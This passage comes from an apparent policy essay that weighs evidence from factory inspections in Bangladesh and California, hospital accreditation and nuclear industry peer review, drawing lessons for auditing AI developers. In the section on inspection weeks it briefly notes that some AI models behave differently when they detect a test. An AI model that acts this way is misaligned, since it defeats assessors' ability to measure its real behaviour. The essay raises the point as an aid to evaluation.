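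The committee appointed a chief safety inspector who could not work for any brand, union or factory. It could not interfere with the inspector's timetable or reports without clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence. The brands paid for the programme in proportion to how much they bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each. As with the central pool in Gujarat, no factory hired its own inspector.

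The inspectors checked buildings, electrical systems and fire safety, including the structural faults that social audits had left out. They had two weeks to send each report to the factory's managers, its workers' representatives and the brands, and six weeks to publish it. If they found a severe and immediate danger, they had to warn managers and unions at once.

Each repair had a deadline. Brands had to agree terms that made the repairs affordable, such as higher prices or loans to the factory. They also had to make factories keep paying workers for up to six months if repairs closed the building. A factory that refused to take part would receive warnings and then lose the brand's orders. Workers could complain to the inspector in confidence, and could refuse, without losing pay, to enter a building they reasonably believed was unsafe.

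By November 2017, factories had fixed 81% of the faults found in the first inspections, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh*. That figure includes repairs that factories had reported but inspectors had not yet verified. More than four years into a five-year programme, 603 factories had completed at least 90% of the work, but only 107 had finished all of it.

Repairs such as a stronger column or a new fire door make a building safer, which a certificate can't do. But the figures have no comparison group, so they don't show how many repairs factories would have made anyway, or how many lives the repairs saved. After Rana Plaza, the government and a rival group of brands also demanded repairs at other factories.

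New agreements replaced the original Accord in 2018, 2021 and 2023. The Clean Clothes Campaign's *The Accord on Safety* reports that the agreement expanded to Pakistan in 2023 and could expand to other countries. In Bangladesh, the RMG Sustainability Council now carries out the inspections. The council reported that it had approved 1,587 factory repair plans by early 2021 (RMG Sustainability Council, 2021). Brands, unions and factory owners run the council together, which creates a risk of capture because the owners help to run the body that inspects them. The Clean Clothes Campaign considers the chief inspector's independence crucial to the programme's success.

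The Accord's main threat was believable because a brand could move its orders to another of Bangladesh's many factories. Customers of frontier AI developers have few alternatives, so the "soft pressure" that Brundage and colleagues hope for may be weaker. Customers would also have to promise in advance to leave a developer that ignored an auditor's findings, as the brands promised to do with factories.

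### An experiment with safety committees

Several American retailers refused to sign the Accord because it gave unions a role and bound companies to arbitration. They helped form a rival group of 29 companies, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which could suspend a factory from supplying any of its members and did so 179 times in five and a half years. In *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024), the economist Laura Boudreau reports a randomised experiment that used one of the Alliance's programmes. The experiment comes close to directly testing whether outside enforcement changes safety practice inside a firm.

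Since 2013, Bangladeshi law has required factories with 50 or more workers to have a safety committee with equal numbers of workers and managers. Committees must meet and assess the factory's risks at least once a quarter, but the government rarely enforced this. Nearly all the factories in the experiment had a committee on paper, yet only 15% of the committees had ever done a risk assessment.

The Alliance was introducing its enforcement programme in stages, so Boudreau could choose at random which factories went first. Of the 84 factories in the sample, which had nearly 92,000 workers, 41 began the programme in 2017 or 2018 and 43 waited. The Alliance trained two workers and two managers from each factory's committee for two days and had the committee write a plan. For six months, the factory had to send evidence within days of completing each required activity. The Alliance checked this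 evidence by phone, by email and on visits, some of them unannounced. Factories that repeatedly failed to send evidence risked suspension.

Boudreau's team visited each factory for a day before the programme, about five months later, and nine or ten months after the first visit. They surveyed managers and 20 randomly chosen workers, checked documents and, on the later visits, inspected the work floor. Boudreau expected stronger committees to encourage workers to report injuries, which could hide a real improvement in safety. The main safety measure therefore combined observable conditions, progress on building repairs, and what workers and managers knew about safety. The team also used two extra measures, visits to the factory's clinic and injuries recorded in its official register. The register was the measure most sensitive to changes in reporting.

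The table gives the average difference between the two groups in standard deviations. "n.s." marks results that were not statistically significant even at the lenient 10% level. Four factories dropped out, leaving 80.

| Outcome | All factories, 5 months | All factories, 9–10 months | Better-managed, 5 months | Worse-managed, 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the committee law | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.08 (n.s.) |
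| Safety indicators | 0.16 | 0.08 (n.s.) | 0.23 | 0.06 (n.s.) |
| Job satisfaction and mental well-being | −0.14 | 0.07 (n.s.) | −0.03 (n.s.) | −0.27 |

After five months, 56% of the committees in the programme had done a risk assessment, compared with 15% of the others. They also met about 50% more often. Workers were between 9% and 18% more likely to be using properly guarded machines and wearing the protective equipment they needed. The programme had no measurable effect on wages or employment, and did not appear to reduce productivity.

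In the 62 factories with usable clinic records, the share of workers who visited the clinic each day was 15% to 16% lower under the programme, a difference that was barely significant at the 10% level. Officially recorded injuries were 25% higher, though this could be due to chance, and the increase was entirely in minor injuries. We would expect this pattern if factories became safer while workers became more willing to report injuries. Someone who looked only at the injury register might have concluded that the committees had made the factories less safe.

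The advocates' claim about culture depends on new behaviour lasting after the overseer leaves. Three or four months after the intensive monitoring ended, compliance was as strong as it had been at five months, but the safety gain had halved, and the Alliance was still monitoring the factories in other ways. Boudreau found signs that workers and managers shared more information about safety, but little evidence that they cooperated better or that workers gained more influence. The programme seems to have established some new routines, but these are only part of a safety culture.

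The programme clearly improved compliance in better-managed factories, which Boudreau defined as those whose managers met workers more often than most to discuss production. It hardly changed compliance in the other factories, where job satisfaction fell. Workers there may have seen a new committee accomplish nothing and concluded that their employer would not listen. The difference in safety gains between the two groups could be due to chance. If AI companies are similar, outside enforcement may do least in the badly run ones, where people most want it to work.

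Close monitoring did not give the Alliance accurate information either. At 13 of the 36 factories that had taken part by the second visit, the Alliance's records showed a risk assessment that the factory's committee had not done. A couple of those factories had falsified the record, and at a few others managers had done the assessment without the committee.

The factories waiting to join the programme may have started preparing for it, which would make the measured effects too small. The programme did not speed up building repairs, perhaps because the remaining repairs were expensive. Nobody died in an accident at these factories during the study, so the results can't show whether committees prevent disasters like Rana Plaza.

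### Government inspections in California

The Bangladeshi programmes relied on private buyers, while in the United States government inspectors enforce workplace safety law. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that it had not. Relative to the others, the inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries (95% confidence interval about 2% to 18%) and 26% lower injury costs (about 8% to 51%). The study found no loss of jobs or sales and no effect on firms' survival.

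The study is weaker than a true randomised experiment because the researchers didn't have the full list from which the state had drawn the workplaces. They instead built a comparison group from firms in the same industry and region. The US Department of Labor's review of the study, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, rates its causal evidence as moderate for this reason. But the two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections. The study counted injuries through workers' compensation claims, so a drop in reporting could explain some of the fall. It explains the larger fall in costs less convincingly, because serious injuries are expensive and hard to hide.

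A later study of a US federal programme that assigned some inspections at random had a similar result. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a drop of 9%. Extra random inspections had achieved little in Gujarat. Even in the United States, where they reduced injuries, Johnson and colleagues estimate that inspectors could have prevented up to twice as many by visiting the workplaces where a statistical model predicted an inspection would help most.

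## Hospital accreditation and staff safety culture

Researchers have surveyed hospital staff in several countries about matters such as how seriously their managers take safety, often with the same questionnaire, and compared the answers from accredited and unaccredited hospitals. These comparisons are the most direct evidence on whether outside audits improve safety culture. The study of Californian workplaces measured injuries, but not whether workers thought their managers took safety more seriously after an inspection.

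### How accreditation works

A hospital gains accreditation when outside assessors find that it meets published standards. In the United States, a hospital that wants payment from Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for people aged 65 and over, must either be accredited by an approved private organisation or pass an inspection by a state agency. About 75% of hospital organisations pay for accreditation (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018, *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*). One accreditor, the Joint Commission, has more than 80% of the market.

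Joint Commission surveyors arrive unannounced every 18 to 36 months and stay for about a week. According to Miller's *Under Scrutiny*, they watch how staff wash their hands, manage medicines and keep notes. A hospital that does badly can lose its accreditation or, in extreme cases, close. Surveyors look mainly at whether the hospital has the right staff, policies and procedures, and less at how well its patients do.

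Hospitals choose and pay their accreditors, who also advise them on how to prepare for inspections. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, accounting firms have faced legal limits on advising the companies they audit.

### How the questionnaire measures culture

The Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture comes from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). AHRQ released a second version in 2019, according to its *SOPS® Hospital Survey*, but the studies from Brazil, Jordan and South Korea used the original. The original has 42 items in twelve dimensions, such as teamwork, staffing and blame for mistakes. For 33 items, staff say how far they agree with a statement, for example that only luck has prevented more serious mistakes. For the other nine, they say how often something happens, from "never" to "always".

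A response counts as positive if it describes a safe workplace, so disagreeing that only luck prevents mistakes is positive. The score for a dimension is the percentage of valid responses that are positive. Suppose 100 nurses each answer the three items about blame, and 123 of their 300 responses are positive:

123 / 300 = 41%

By convention, a score of 75% or more counts as a strength and 50% or less as a weakness. Staff also give their workplace an overall safety grade and say how many events they have reported in the past 12 months. An event is a mistake or other incident that harmed, or could have harmed, a patient.

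Preparing for accreditation can change safety culture scores even if safety stays the same. A nurse who learns stricter standards may start to notice faults and give lower scores, while another may learn which answers are expected from staff at a well-run hospital and give higher ones.

Some dimensions also measure culture poorly. *The association between experience of hospital accreditation and nurses' perception* (Kwan, Seo and Lee, 2021) assessed South Korean nurses' answers using Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that is close to 1 when people answer related items consistently. The questionnaire's guide sets 0.6 as the minimum, but the items on blame reached only 0.22. In the same survey, 90.6% of responses about how often staff report near misses and harmless mistakes were positive, compared with 22.9% of those about blame. Nurses who expect blame probably don't report nearly everything.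 Kwan and colleagues take the high figure to mean that nurses believe they should report near misses, which doesn't show that they do.

### A Brazilian hospital network

The largest of these studies, *Association between hospital accreditation and healthcare providers' perceptions of patient safety culture* (Lima, da Silva and colleagues, 2025), analysed 259,268 responses to yearly surveys at 71 private hospitals from 2014 to 2022. All the hospitals belonged to one network, which also employed several of the authors. The table gives each group's median score over the whole period.

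| Dimension | Accredited | Unaccredited |
|---|---|---|
| Staff feel free to speak up and question superiors | 47% | 47% |
| Staff hear about errors and what changed as a result | 62% | 60% |
| Staff report mistakes and near misses | 62% | 61% |
| Hospital management supports safety | 77% | 77% |
| Units work well together | 63% | 64% |
| Colleagues within a unit work well together | 72% | 73% |
| Information survives shift changes and transfers | 54% | 55% |
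| The hospital learns and improves | 81% | 80% |
| Supervisors promote safety | 73% | 76% |
| Overall perception of safety | 63% | 61% |
| Mistakes do not lead to blame | 41% | 41% |
| There are enough staff | 51% | 53% |

Accredited and non-accredited hospitals had nearly identical scores. Only two differences were statistically significant. Accredited hospitals scored higher on overall safety but lower on supervisors. Both groups scored worst on blame and on speaking up, the areas where advocates of audits expect outside scrutiny to help worried employees most.

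The trends are more favourable to accreditation. Scores in accredited hospitals rose significantly in eleven of the twelve dimensions, including blame and speaking up, but did not change significantly for the reporting of mistakes. In unaccredited hospitals, scores for reporting fell and no others changed significantly. An average over eight years could hide the fact that one group started with lower scores and finished with higher ones. But only 16 hospitals stayed unaccredited throughout, and trends are harder to detect in a small group, so culture may have improved in those hospitals too.

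Staff in accredited hospitals were also more likely to have reported an event themselves in the past year. The median share was 54.9% in accredited hospitals and 46.4% in unaccredited ones. The estimated gap was 8.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.1 to 11.3). This is the study's best evidence of a difference in behaviour, although it relies on staff remembering correctly and answering honestly. As with the problem logs of nuclear plants, more reports probably mean that staff are more willing to report, but accredited hospitals could also have had more incidents, for example because they treated sicker patients.

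The hospitals had the same owner and therefore the same safety manual, internal audits and campaigns to encourage reporting, which makes the comparison fairer. But each hospital decided whether to seek accreditation. A director who cares about safety may both apply for accreditation and encourage staff to report mistakes, so the two would be correlated even if accreditation had no effect. Lima and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that accreditation caused the improvement. A stricter test would take the 13 hospitals that gained accreditation during the study and compare each one before and after.

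### Jordan and South Korea

Smaller studies in two other countries found little or no difference. *The influence of hospital accreditation on nurses' perceptions of patient safety culture* (Oweidat, Atiyeh and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 395 nurses in Jordan, 254 at three accredited hospitals and 141 at three unaccredited ones. The survey found no significant difference between the two groups' views of safety culture.

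This result deserves little weight either way. One sentence in the paper's results section describes the difference as significant, which contradicts the abstract and discussion. The average total scores were close, at 50.3 for accredited hospitals and 49.2 for the others, but scores on individual dimensions differed widely. On blame, 76% of responses in accredited hospitals were positive, compared with 66% in unaccredited ones. On overall safety, the figures were 52% and 73%. With only three hospitals in each group, one unusually good or bad hospital could produce gaps like these.

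In 2014, Kwan and colleagues surveyed 310 nurses at three accredited and three unaccredited hospitals in the same South Korean city, matched by size. Nurses who had been through accreditation rated overall safety slightly higher. The difference was statistically significant but tiny. The other dimensions of culture, mainly working conditions and management support, together explained about 42% of the variation in ratings, and going through accreditation explained only 0.7 percentage points more.

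That analysis may understate the effect of accreditation. It compared nurses who gave similar ratings to their managers and working conditions, but accreditation might improve safety by improving both. If so, adjusting for them removed part of accreditation's effect from the estimate. The country's accreditation programme was also still in its first cycle, so any effect on culture may have had little time to develop.

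### One hospital before and after

Surveys at a single point in time can't show whether culture changed. *The influence of hospital accreditation* (Andres, Song and colleagues, 2019) surveyed doctors, nurses and other clinical staff at a large public teaching hospital in Hong Kong nine months before an Australian body accredited it, then three months and 15 months after.

Their questionnaire was about organisational culture in general. For each of five topics, staff divided 100 points among four imaginary hospitals according to how closely each resembled their own. One was like a family, one was enterprising, one ran on formal rules and one focused mainly on getting the job done. Andres and colleagues were most interested in the rule-bound type, because earlier research suggested that bureaucratic hospitals find it harder to improve. But formal rules such as surgical checklists can also protect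 patients, so a lower score for rules doesn't necessarily mean better safety.

Before accreditation, staff gave the rule-bound hospital an average of 41.9 points. Three months afterwards the average had dropped to 39.5, a statistically significant change. A year later it had risen to 40.8, which was no longer significantly different from the original score. Andres and colleagues suggest that staff had at first hoped for a real change and then lost that hope.

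Scores changed differently in each profession, which an average for the whole organisation can hide. Nurses' scores for the rule-bound type fell and stayed down, while doctors' scores returned almost to where they began. Allied health professionals, such as therapists, showed no clear change at first, but their score had risen from 41.3 to 47.6 by the last survey. In interviews, they said they felt left out of the changes.

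The evidence that the change faded is weak. Only 545 of the 2,781 staff invited (20%) answered the first survey, and 141 answered the last one, including 14 doctors. The study had no comparison hospital, so other events in the hospital could have caused both the fall and the rebound. Still, the timing of the surveys matters, because the study would have reported a clear improvement in culture if it had stopped after three months.

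### The wider literature and job stress

*The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* (Hussein, Pavlova and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 76 studies from 22 countries. It concludes that accreditation has a consistent positive effect on safety culture, but it bases this on only five studies, four of them favourable. One of those four was the Hong Kong study, which didn't measure safety culture and found no significant overall change after 15 months. The review's lead author works for Saudi Arabia's hospital accreditation agency.

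The evidence that accreditation improves procedures is stronger. Of 26 studies of adequate quality that measured performance, such as whether staff followed treatment guidelines, 18 found a benefit and none found harm. Hussein and colleagues found no link between accreditation and patient satisfaction, and the results on deaths were mixed. It makes sense that procedures would improve most, because surveyors mainly check procedures.

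Accreditation can also raise job stress, as four studies in the review found. In one of them, nurses were more anxious and depressed while their hospital prepared for a visit, and their sleep and job satisfaction improved after the visit. The effect may therefore be temporary, but hospitals go through accreditation repeatedly. The safety committees in Bangladesh also reduced job satisfaction in the worse-managed factories. Staff who associate safety work mainly with extra paperwork and worry may come to resent it.

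Only one of the 76 studies was a randomised trial. It took place in KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, and found little or no link between accreditation and measures of quality. Hussein and colleagues rate its methods as fair and caution against generalising from it. Without more trials, researchers can't easily tell whether differences in quality come from accreditation or from the kind of hospital that seeks it.

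### Accreditation and patient deaths

Lam and colleagues compared patient deaths at 3,337 accredited American hospitals and 1,063 that relied on state inspection. Their data covered more than 4.2 million Medicare admissions in 2014 for 15 common illnesses and six kinds of surgery. They adjusted for patients' age, sex, other illnesses and poverty, and for the size, location and type of hospital.

| Outcome | Accredited | State-inspected |
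|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical patients | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgical patients | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical patients | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical patients | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating of their experience, out of 5 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The difference in deaths among medical patients had a P value of 0.03, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. But Lam and colleagues had set a threshold of 0.0125 because they were making four comparisons, and each extra comparison raises the risk of a false positive. They conclude that accreditation had no meaningful association with deaths. Accredited hospitals had slightly fewer readmissions among medical patients, and their patients were slightly less satisfied. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those accredited by other organizations.

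Porter reports in *Biased Against Accredited Hospitals?* that the Joint Commission disputed the study. It pointed out that 93% of the state-inspected hospitals had fewer than 100 beds, while two-thirds of the accredited ones had more, and that large hospitals treat sicker patients. It also calculated that its hospitals had 12,000 fewer deaths, by multiplying the difference in death rates of 0.4 percentage points by three million admissions. That figure depends on the difference being real and on accreditation having caused it.

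The objection about sicker patients has some merit, because insurance records show which illnesses a patient had but little about how severe they were. That could hide a benefit of accreditation. Lam and colleagues point to a bias in the other direction, and nobody knows which is larger. Hospitals with more money are more likely to choose accreditation and might have better results anyway.

The study compares hospitals inspected by private accreditors with hospitals inspected by the government, so it can't show that hospitals would be as safe with no inspection. A summary of the study, AHRQ PSNet's *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (2018), suggests that the two forms of inspection may have become similar in method and effectiveness. The results do suggest that private accreditors achieve little more than government inspectors, which is relevant to Brundage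 and colleagues' preference for private auditors of AI.

Results from other countries are mixed. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* reports that deaths from heart attacks and strokes in South Korean hospitals fell after accreditation. It compared the same hospitals before and after, so general improvements in treating these conditions could explain part of the fall. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* used a comparison group and found no significant overall improvement and a possible increase in deaths, which it tentatively attributes to accredited hospitals beginning to receive sicker patients.

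Pellegrini (2019), in a column for surgeons, counts 170 articles with a statistical analysis, of which 79% favoured accreditation or certification and 2% were negative. If most of these studies compare hospitals that chose accreditation with hospitals that did not, they may all share the same bias, and more such studies would not remove it. Pellegrini's argument that researchers should measure the outcomes accreditation is meant to improve is more persuasive than the count.

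### Fewer deaths during inspection weeks

One way to avoid self-selection is to compare each hospital with itself at different times. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) does this for 1,984 American hospitals that the Joint Commission inspected between 2008 and 2012. It compares Medicare patients admitted during the week of an inspection with those admitted in the three weeks before or the three weeks after. The hospitals didn't know when the inspectors would come, so the two groups of patients should have been alike, and according to their records, they were.

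Of the patients admitted during inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in other weeks. After adjustment, the difference was 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22), or about one fewer death for every 800 patients. In major teaching hospitals, the death rate fell from 6.41% to 5.93%, an adjusted difference of 0.38 points. To check whether chance could explain the overall result, Barnett and colleagues shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times. The real fall was larger than 99.5% of the changes from the shuffled dates.

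The researchers didn't find this improvement in most of the things surveyors check. Infections with *Clostridium difficile*, a common hospital bacterium, did not fall significantly, and neither did the safety problems on two standard lists. According to Miller, the researchers suspect that doctors and nurses were more attentive because people were watching them. Lead author Michael Barnett compared them to drivers who slow down when they see a police car.

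The improvement disappeared soon after the surveyors left. If an inspection had changed the culture, deaths should have been lower in the weeks after it than in the weeks before. Staff could evidently provide safer care with much the same resources, just as the auditors in Gujarat could report honestly when the rules changed. They put safety ahead of competing priorities for a week, then went back to their usual practice. In a safety culture as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines it, staff should put safety first even when they are not being observed.

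A kinder interpretation is that even staff who care deeply about safety may be able to make a little more effort for a week than they could sustain all year. One of the researchers, Anupam Jena, described an inspection as "an enormous fire drill". The study also can't rule out a lasting benefit from accreditation, because it compared inspection weeks with surrounding weeks at accredited hospitals. If the possibility of a surprise visit keeps staff careful all year, deaths would be lower in every week of the study, and comparing weeks would not show the benefit.

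The same ambiguity applies to a hospital where nothing changes during an inspection. Its staff may always be careful, or they may not care about the inspection. An assessor needs an independent measure of safety to tell which is true. AI assessors have to consider whether the models, as well as the staff, change their behavior during an assessment, because some models do so when they detect a test.

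Healthcare Dive reports an estimate that large teaching hospitals could prevent 3,600 deaths by staying as vigilant all year as they are during inspections. The Joint Commission responded by urging hospitals to treat every week like inspection week, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient mortality drops during inspections*. That advice would be hard to turn into a standard because nobody has identified what staff did differently during inspections. AcademyHealth notes that hospitals often train staff in "survey readiness", which may differ from readiness to care for patients.

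### Visits at short notice

A hospital that knows the date of an inspection can hide its problems from the assessors. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety* (Scanlan, Flenady and colleagues, 2026) lists some tactics described in earlier research. Managers put their most rule-abiding staff on duty, befriend the assessors, distract them from weak areas and arrange the timetable so that the assessors miss problems. The Joint Commission switched to unannounced visits in 2006. Since July 2023, Australia has required all hospitals to accept assessment at short notice, for example 48 hours.

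There is little evidence that unannounced visits work better than announced ones. A nationwide trial in Denmark randomly assigned hospitals to one or the other, and assessors found no more problems on unannounced visits. Either the hospitals had not been hiding much, or the assessors missed the same things on both kinds of visit. The trial didn't measure safety culture, and a hospital that can't predict its next visit might stay careful for longer even if assessors find no more problems.

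Scanlan and colleagues plan to study safety culture directly at two public hospitals in Queensland, one with 331 beds and the other with 36. Their paper is a protocol, so it describes the methods but has no results yet. They will collect figures on deaths, infections, falls, medication errors and other outcomes for the 12 months before the hospitals' first short-notice assessment and the six months after it. Neither the hospitals nor the researchers know when the assessors will come. Staff will complete an Australian version of the safety culture questionnaire before and after the assessment, and some will also be interviewed afterwards.

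Combining records, surveys and interviews should help the researchers tell whether staff changed their behaviour or only how they answered questions. But both hospitals belong to the same health service and neither serves as a comparison, so the effects of a new manager or a staff shortage could be mistaken for those of the assessment. Six months may also be too short to show whether a change lasts, because the change in Hong Kong was visible at three months and had faded at 15.

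A larger study could compare hospitals that have had their first short-notice visit with similar ones that are still waiting. If officials randomized the order of visits, as Boudreau did for the Bangladeshi factories, hospitals could no longer choose to be in the group visited first.

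## Peer review of American nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

Since 1980, people who run American nuclear plants have visited and assessed each other's plants. The utilities that own the plants created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to organise these visits. They also pay for INPO and fill its board, so it isn't an independent auditor in the usual sense, but it still has a good reputation. Stoneturn Consultants' *From Three Mile Island to the Future* (2011) notes that the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered INPO central to making nuclear power safer and recommended it as a model for other dangerous industries.

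### Why the industry founded INPO

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. Control room instruments showed the valve as closed, so the operators took the wrong steps and the core partly melted, as UCLA Anderson Review's *What Delivers a 20-to-1 ROI in the Energy Business?* explains. Some radiation escaped, and the damage, cleanup and lawsuits cost billions of dollars.

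The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) investigated the accident and concluded that the main deficiencies in reactor safety "are not hardware problems, they are management problems", according to its research survey *Safety Culture* (2002). A presidential commission said that a plant could meet every regulation and still be unsafe, and called on the industry to set and police its own standards. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. By the end of 1980, every American utility that was running or building a nuclear plant had joined, and by 1985 INPO had more than 400 employees.

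The utilities had selfish reasons to join. Because they could generate electricity in other ways, the government might have closed every nuclear plant after a second accident at any one of them. The head of Detroit Edison told his fellow chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee" (Taylor and Wolak, 2012, *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk in the Financial Services*). The utilities also hoped that policing themselves would spare them stricter regulation.

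Liability and insurance gave them further reasons. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the owners of all American reactors share the cost of a major accident at any one of them. Devanney, who writes an outspoken blog about nuclear power, argues that this made the plants one another's insurers, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The National Research Council reports that plants with high INPO grades can also get a discount on their liability insurance.

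INPO has no legal power to close a plant, but a utility that ignored INPO had to consider that the NRC does. In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut down plants or delay starting them until they had dealt with specific safety problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

Frontier AI developers have only some of these incentives. An accident at one developer might bring restrictions on all of them, but no comparable American law makes them pay for each other's accidents. They also compete for the same customers. In the 1980s, most American utilities sold power at regulated prices in their own territories, so they lost little by teaching each other to run reactors well.

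### How a review works

According to the National Research Council's 2014 account, an INPO team that includes experienced staff on loan from other plants visits each plant every two years for about two weeks. The reviewers watch people at work, interview them and meet daily to compare notes. They assess the staff's knowledge, the condition of the equipment, the quality of procedures and the effectiveness of managers. They then present a report and a numerical grade to the plant's managers and the utility's chief executive. If the grade is low, INPO may ask the chief executive to come and explain what the company has done about the problems. By August 2010 INPO had carried out more than 1,200 reviews, an average of more than 16 per plant.

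*Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* (Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen, 2003) describes the strengths and weaknesses of this method as used by the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which modelled its international reviews on INPO's. WANO's reviewers compare what they see with how they do the same job at their own plants, so they can notice dangers that a checklist leaves out, as the checklist used at Rana Plaza left out the building's structure. They also take good ideas back with them, which an accountant or a hospital surveyor can't do in the same way. But a reviewer who relies on experience may find it hard to say exactly what counts as a fault, and two teams might disagree.

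### Management by embarrassment

Once a year the chief executives meet in private, and INPO's president shows them how each company scored. One of them described the meeting to Joseph Rees, a Virginia Tech professor whose 1994 book, *Hostages of Each Other*, was the first in-depth study of INPO. Rees argues that the safety of American plants changed because their owners came to hold one another to account.

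The meeting begins with the companies graded "one", whose chief executives receive a plaque and much praise. The president works his way down to the "fours" and "fives", and the group then discusses their problems frankly. The chief executive told Rees, in a passage that Taylor and Wolak quote, that seeing the ranking "kind of hits you right between the eyeballs". He called the method "management by embarrassment" and said it worked because of pride, since nobody in the room wanted his peers to think he ran a bad plant.

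According to Rees, the industry had a "fossil fuel mentality" before the accident. Managers had little sense of how much closer supervision a reactor needs than a coal-fired boiler. They controlled workers tightly and got little loyalty in return. INPO tried to change this in the 1980s with a campaign for greater professionalism. It also kept raising its standards, for example after finding mid-decade that American plants performed worse than those in Germany, France, Japan and Switzerland. Its reviewers examined the support a plant got from head office, so a chief executive couldn't treat a bad grade as the plant manager's problem.

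INPO's founders first wanted a board of outsiders to make the institute independent, but they gave up the idea because utilities might not have accepted its authority. Rees found that the utility chief executives on the board rarely overruled INPO's staff, which suggests that the executives had given the staff real freedom to criticise them.

Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, was the hardest early test of that freedom. INPO reported that the plant's managers were unwilling to enforce standards and that its owner, Philadelphia Electric, gave too little support for change. A review a year later again found serious problems. INPO's president wrote a stern letter to the company's chief executive and met him in private, but the next review was still bad. INPO then set up an industry panel, which criticised the company's senior managers so harshly that the board pushed them into early retirement.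 Their successors carried out INPO's reforms.

INPO didn't achieve this alone. In 1987 the NRC had ordered Peach Bottom to shut down after learning that operators were sleeping on duty, and Philadelphia Electric needed the NRC's permission to restart it. The directors may have removed their managers to get the plant running again as much as to satisfy their peers.

The chief executive's story is good evidence that senior executives came to care about their grades. It is weaker evidence about the values of control room staff, who might have worked for a better grade without feeling freer to report a mistake. INPO was also not the only source of new habits. The industry hired many managers from the US Navy's nuclear fleet after 1979, and people in the industry told Stoneturn Consultants that these managers' training shaped its safety culture.

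### Shutdowns and availability

Plants became much more reliable after the accident. Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell nearly tenfold between 1985, when there were about 530, and 2007, according to the NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident*. Workers' radiation exposure fell to about a sixth of its 1985 level.

Plants also ran for more of the year. The usual measure is the capacity factor, the electricity a plant produces in a year divided by what it would produce if it ran at full power the whole time. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that produces 7,884,000 megawatt-hours in a year has a capacity factor of

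7,884,000 / (1,000 × 8,760 hours) = 90%

The average capacity factor of American nuclear plants rose from less than 50% in the early 1970s to almost 91% in 2010. Fewer breakdowns explain some of this rise, but the capacity factor measures output, not safety. Owners also raised it by refuelling every 18 months instead of every 12, and putting off a repair raises it temporarily.

Unplanned shutdowns are a better guide to safety. Most begin with a "scram", the sudden insertion of control rods that stops the nuclear reaction. A scram at high power puts great stress on equipment, so something else may fail while operators are dealing with the original fault. *Learning by accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) studied 5,349 periods of operation at 47 reactors between 1976 and 1991.

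They didn't simply count shutdowns, because a reactor that is already out of service can't shut down. A count would flatter plants that stood idle for months. They instead estimated the risk that a running reactor would stop unexpectedly. In simplified form, their model is

risk = usual risk after that many days of running × factor for that plant and period × adjustment for recent maintenance

If a plant's factor halves from one period to the next, a running reactor there is half as likely as before to stop unexpectedly on any given day, other things being equal. The table gives the average change in risk, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

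| Period | Average run between shutdowns | Share of all shutdowns due to operator error | Risk of an unplanned shutdown, relative to 1976–79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–79 | 26 days | 9.9% | 1 |
| 1980–85 | 33 days | 7.1% | 0.80 (0.73 to 0.87) |
| 1986–91 | 53 days | 4.8% | 0.51 (0.46 to 0.56) |

The risk of an unplanned shutdown roughly halved, mostly after 1985. But a plant with few unplanned shutdowns isn't necessarily safe. Three Mile Island had two reactors, and before the accident the one that survived had the lowest risk of all 47, about a quarter of the average. Its cooling-system valve had the same flaw as the valve in the reactor that melted down.

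### Whether INPO deserves the credit

David and colleagues considered whether plants would have improved anyway as their staff gained experience. Earlier research suggested that this kind of learning slows sharply after a plant's first decade. But the improvement sped up when most of the plants were entering their second decade or well into it, and the reforms that followed the accident explain this more easily. New training and control rooms took years to put in place. Utilities had 12 full-scale control room simulators in 1979 and 71 by 1988.

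The plants with the worst records also improved most. Of the 15 with the highest risk before the accident, 12 improved significantly, compared with three of the 15 with the lowest risk. Some of this could be chance, since plants that had a few unusually bad years would probably have done better afterwards anyway. David and colleagues reply that the best plants should then have got worse, and they didn't. The two Peach Bottom reactors showed no significant improvement by 1986–91, though that period includes the last years of the old management.

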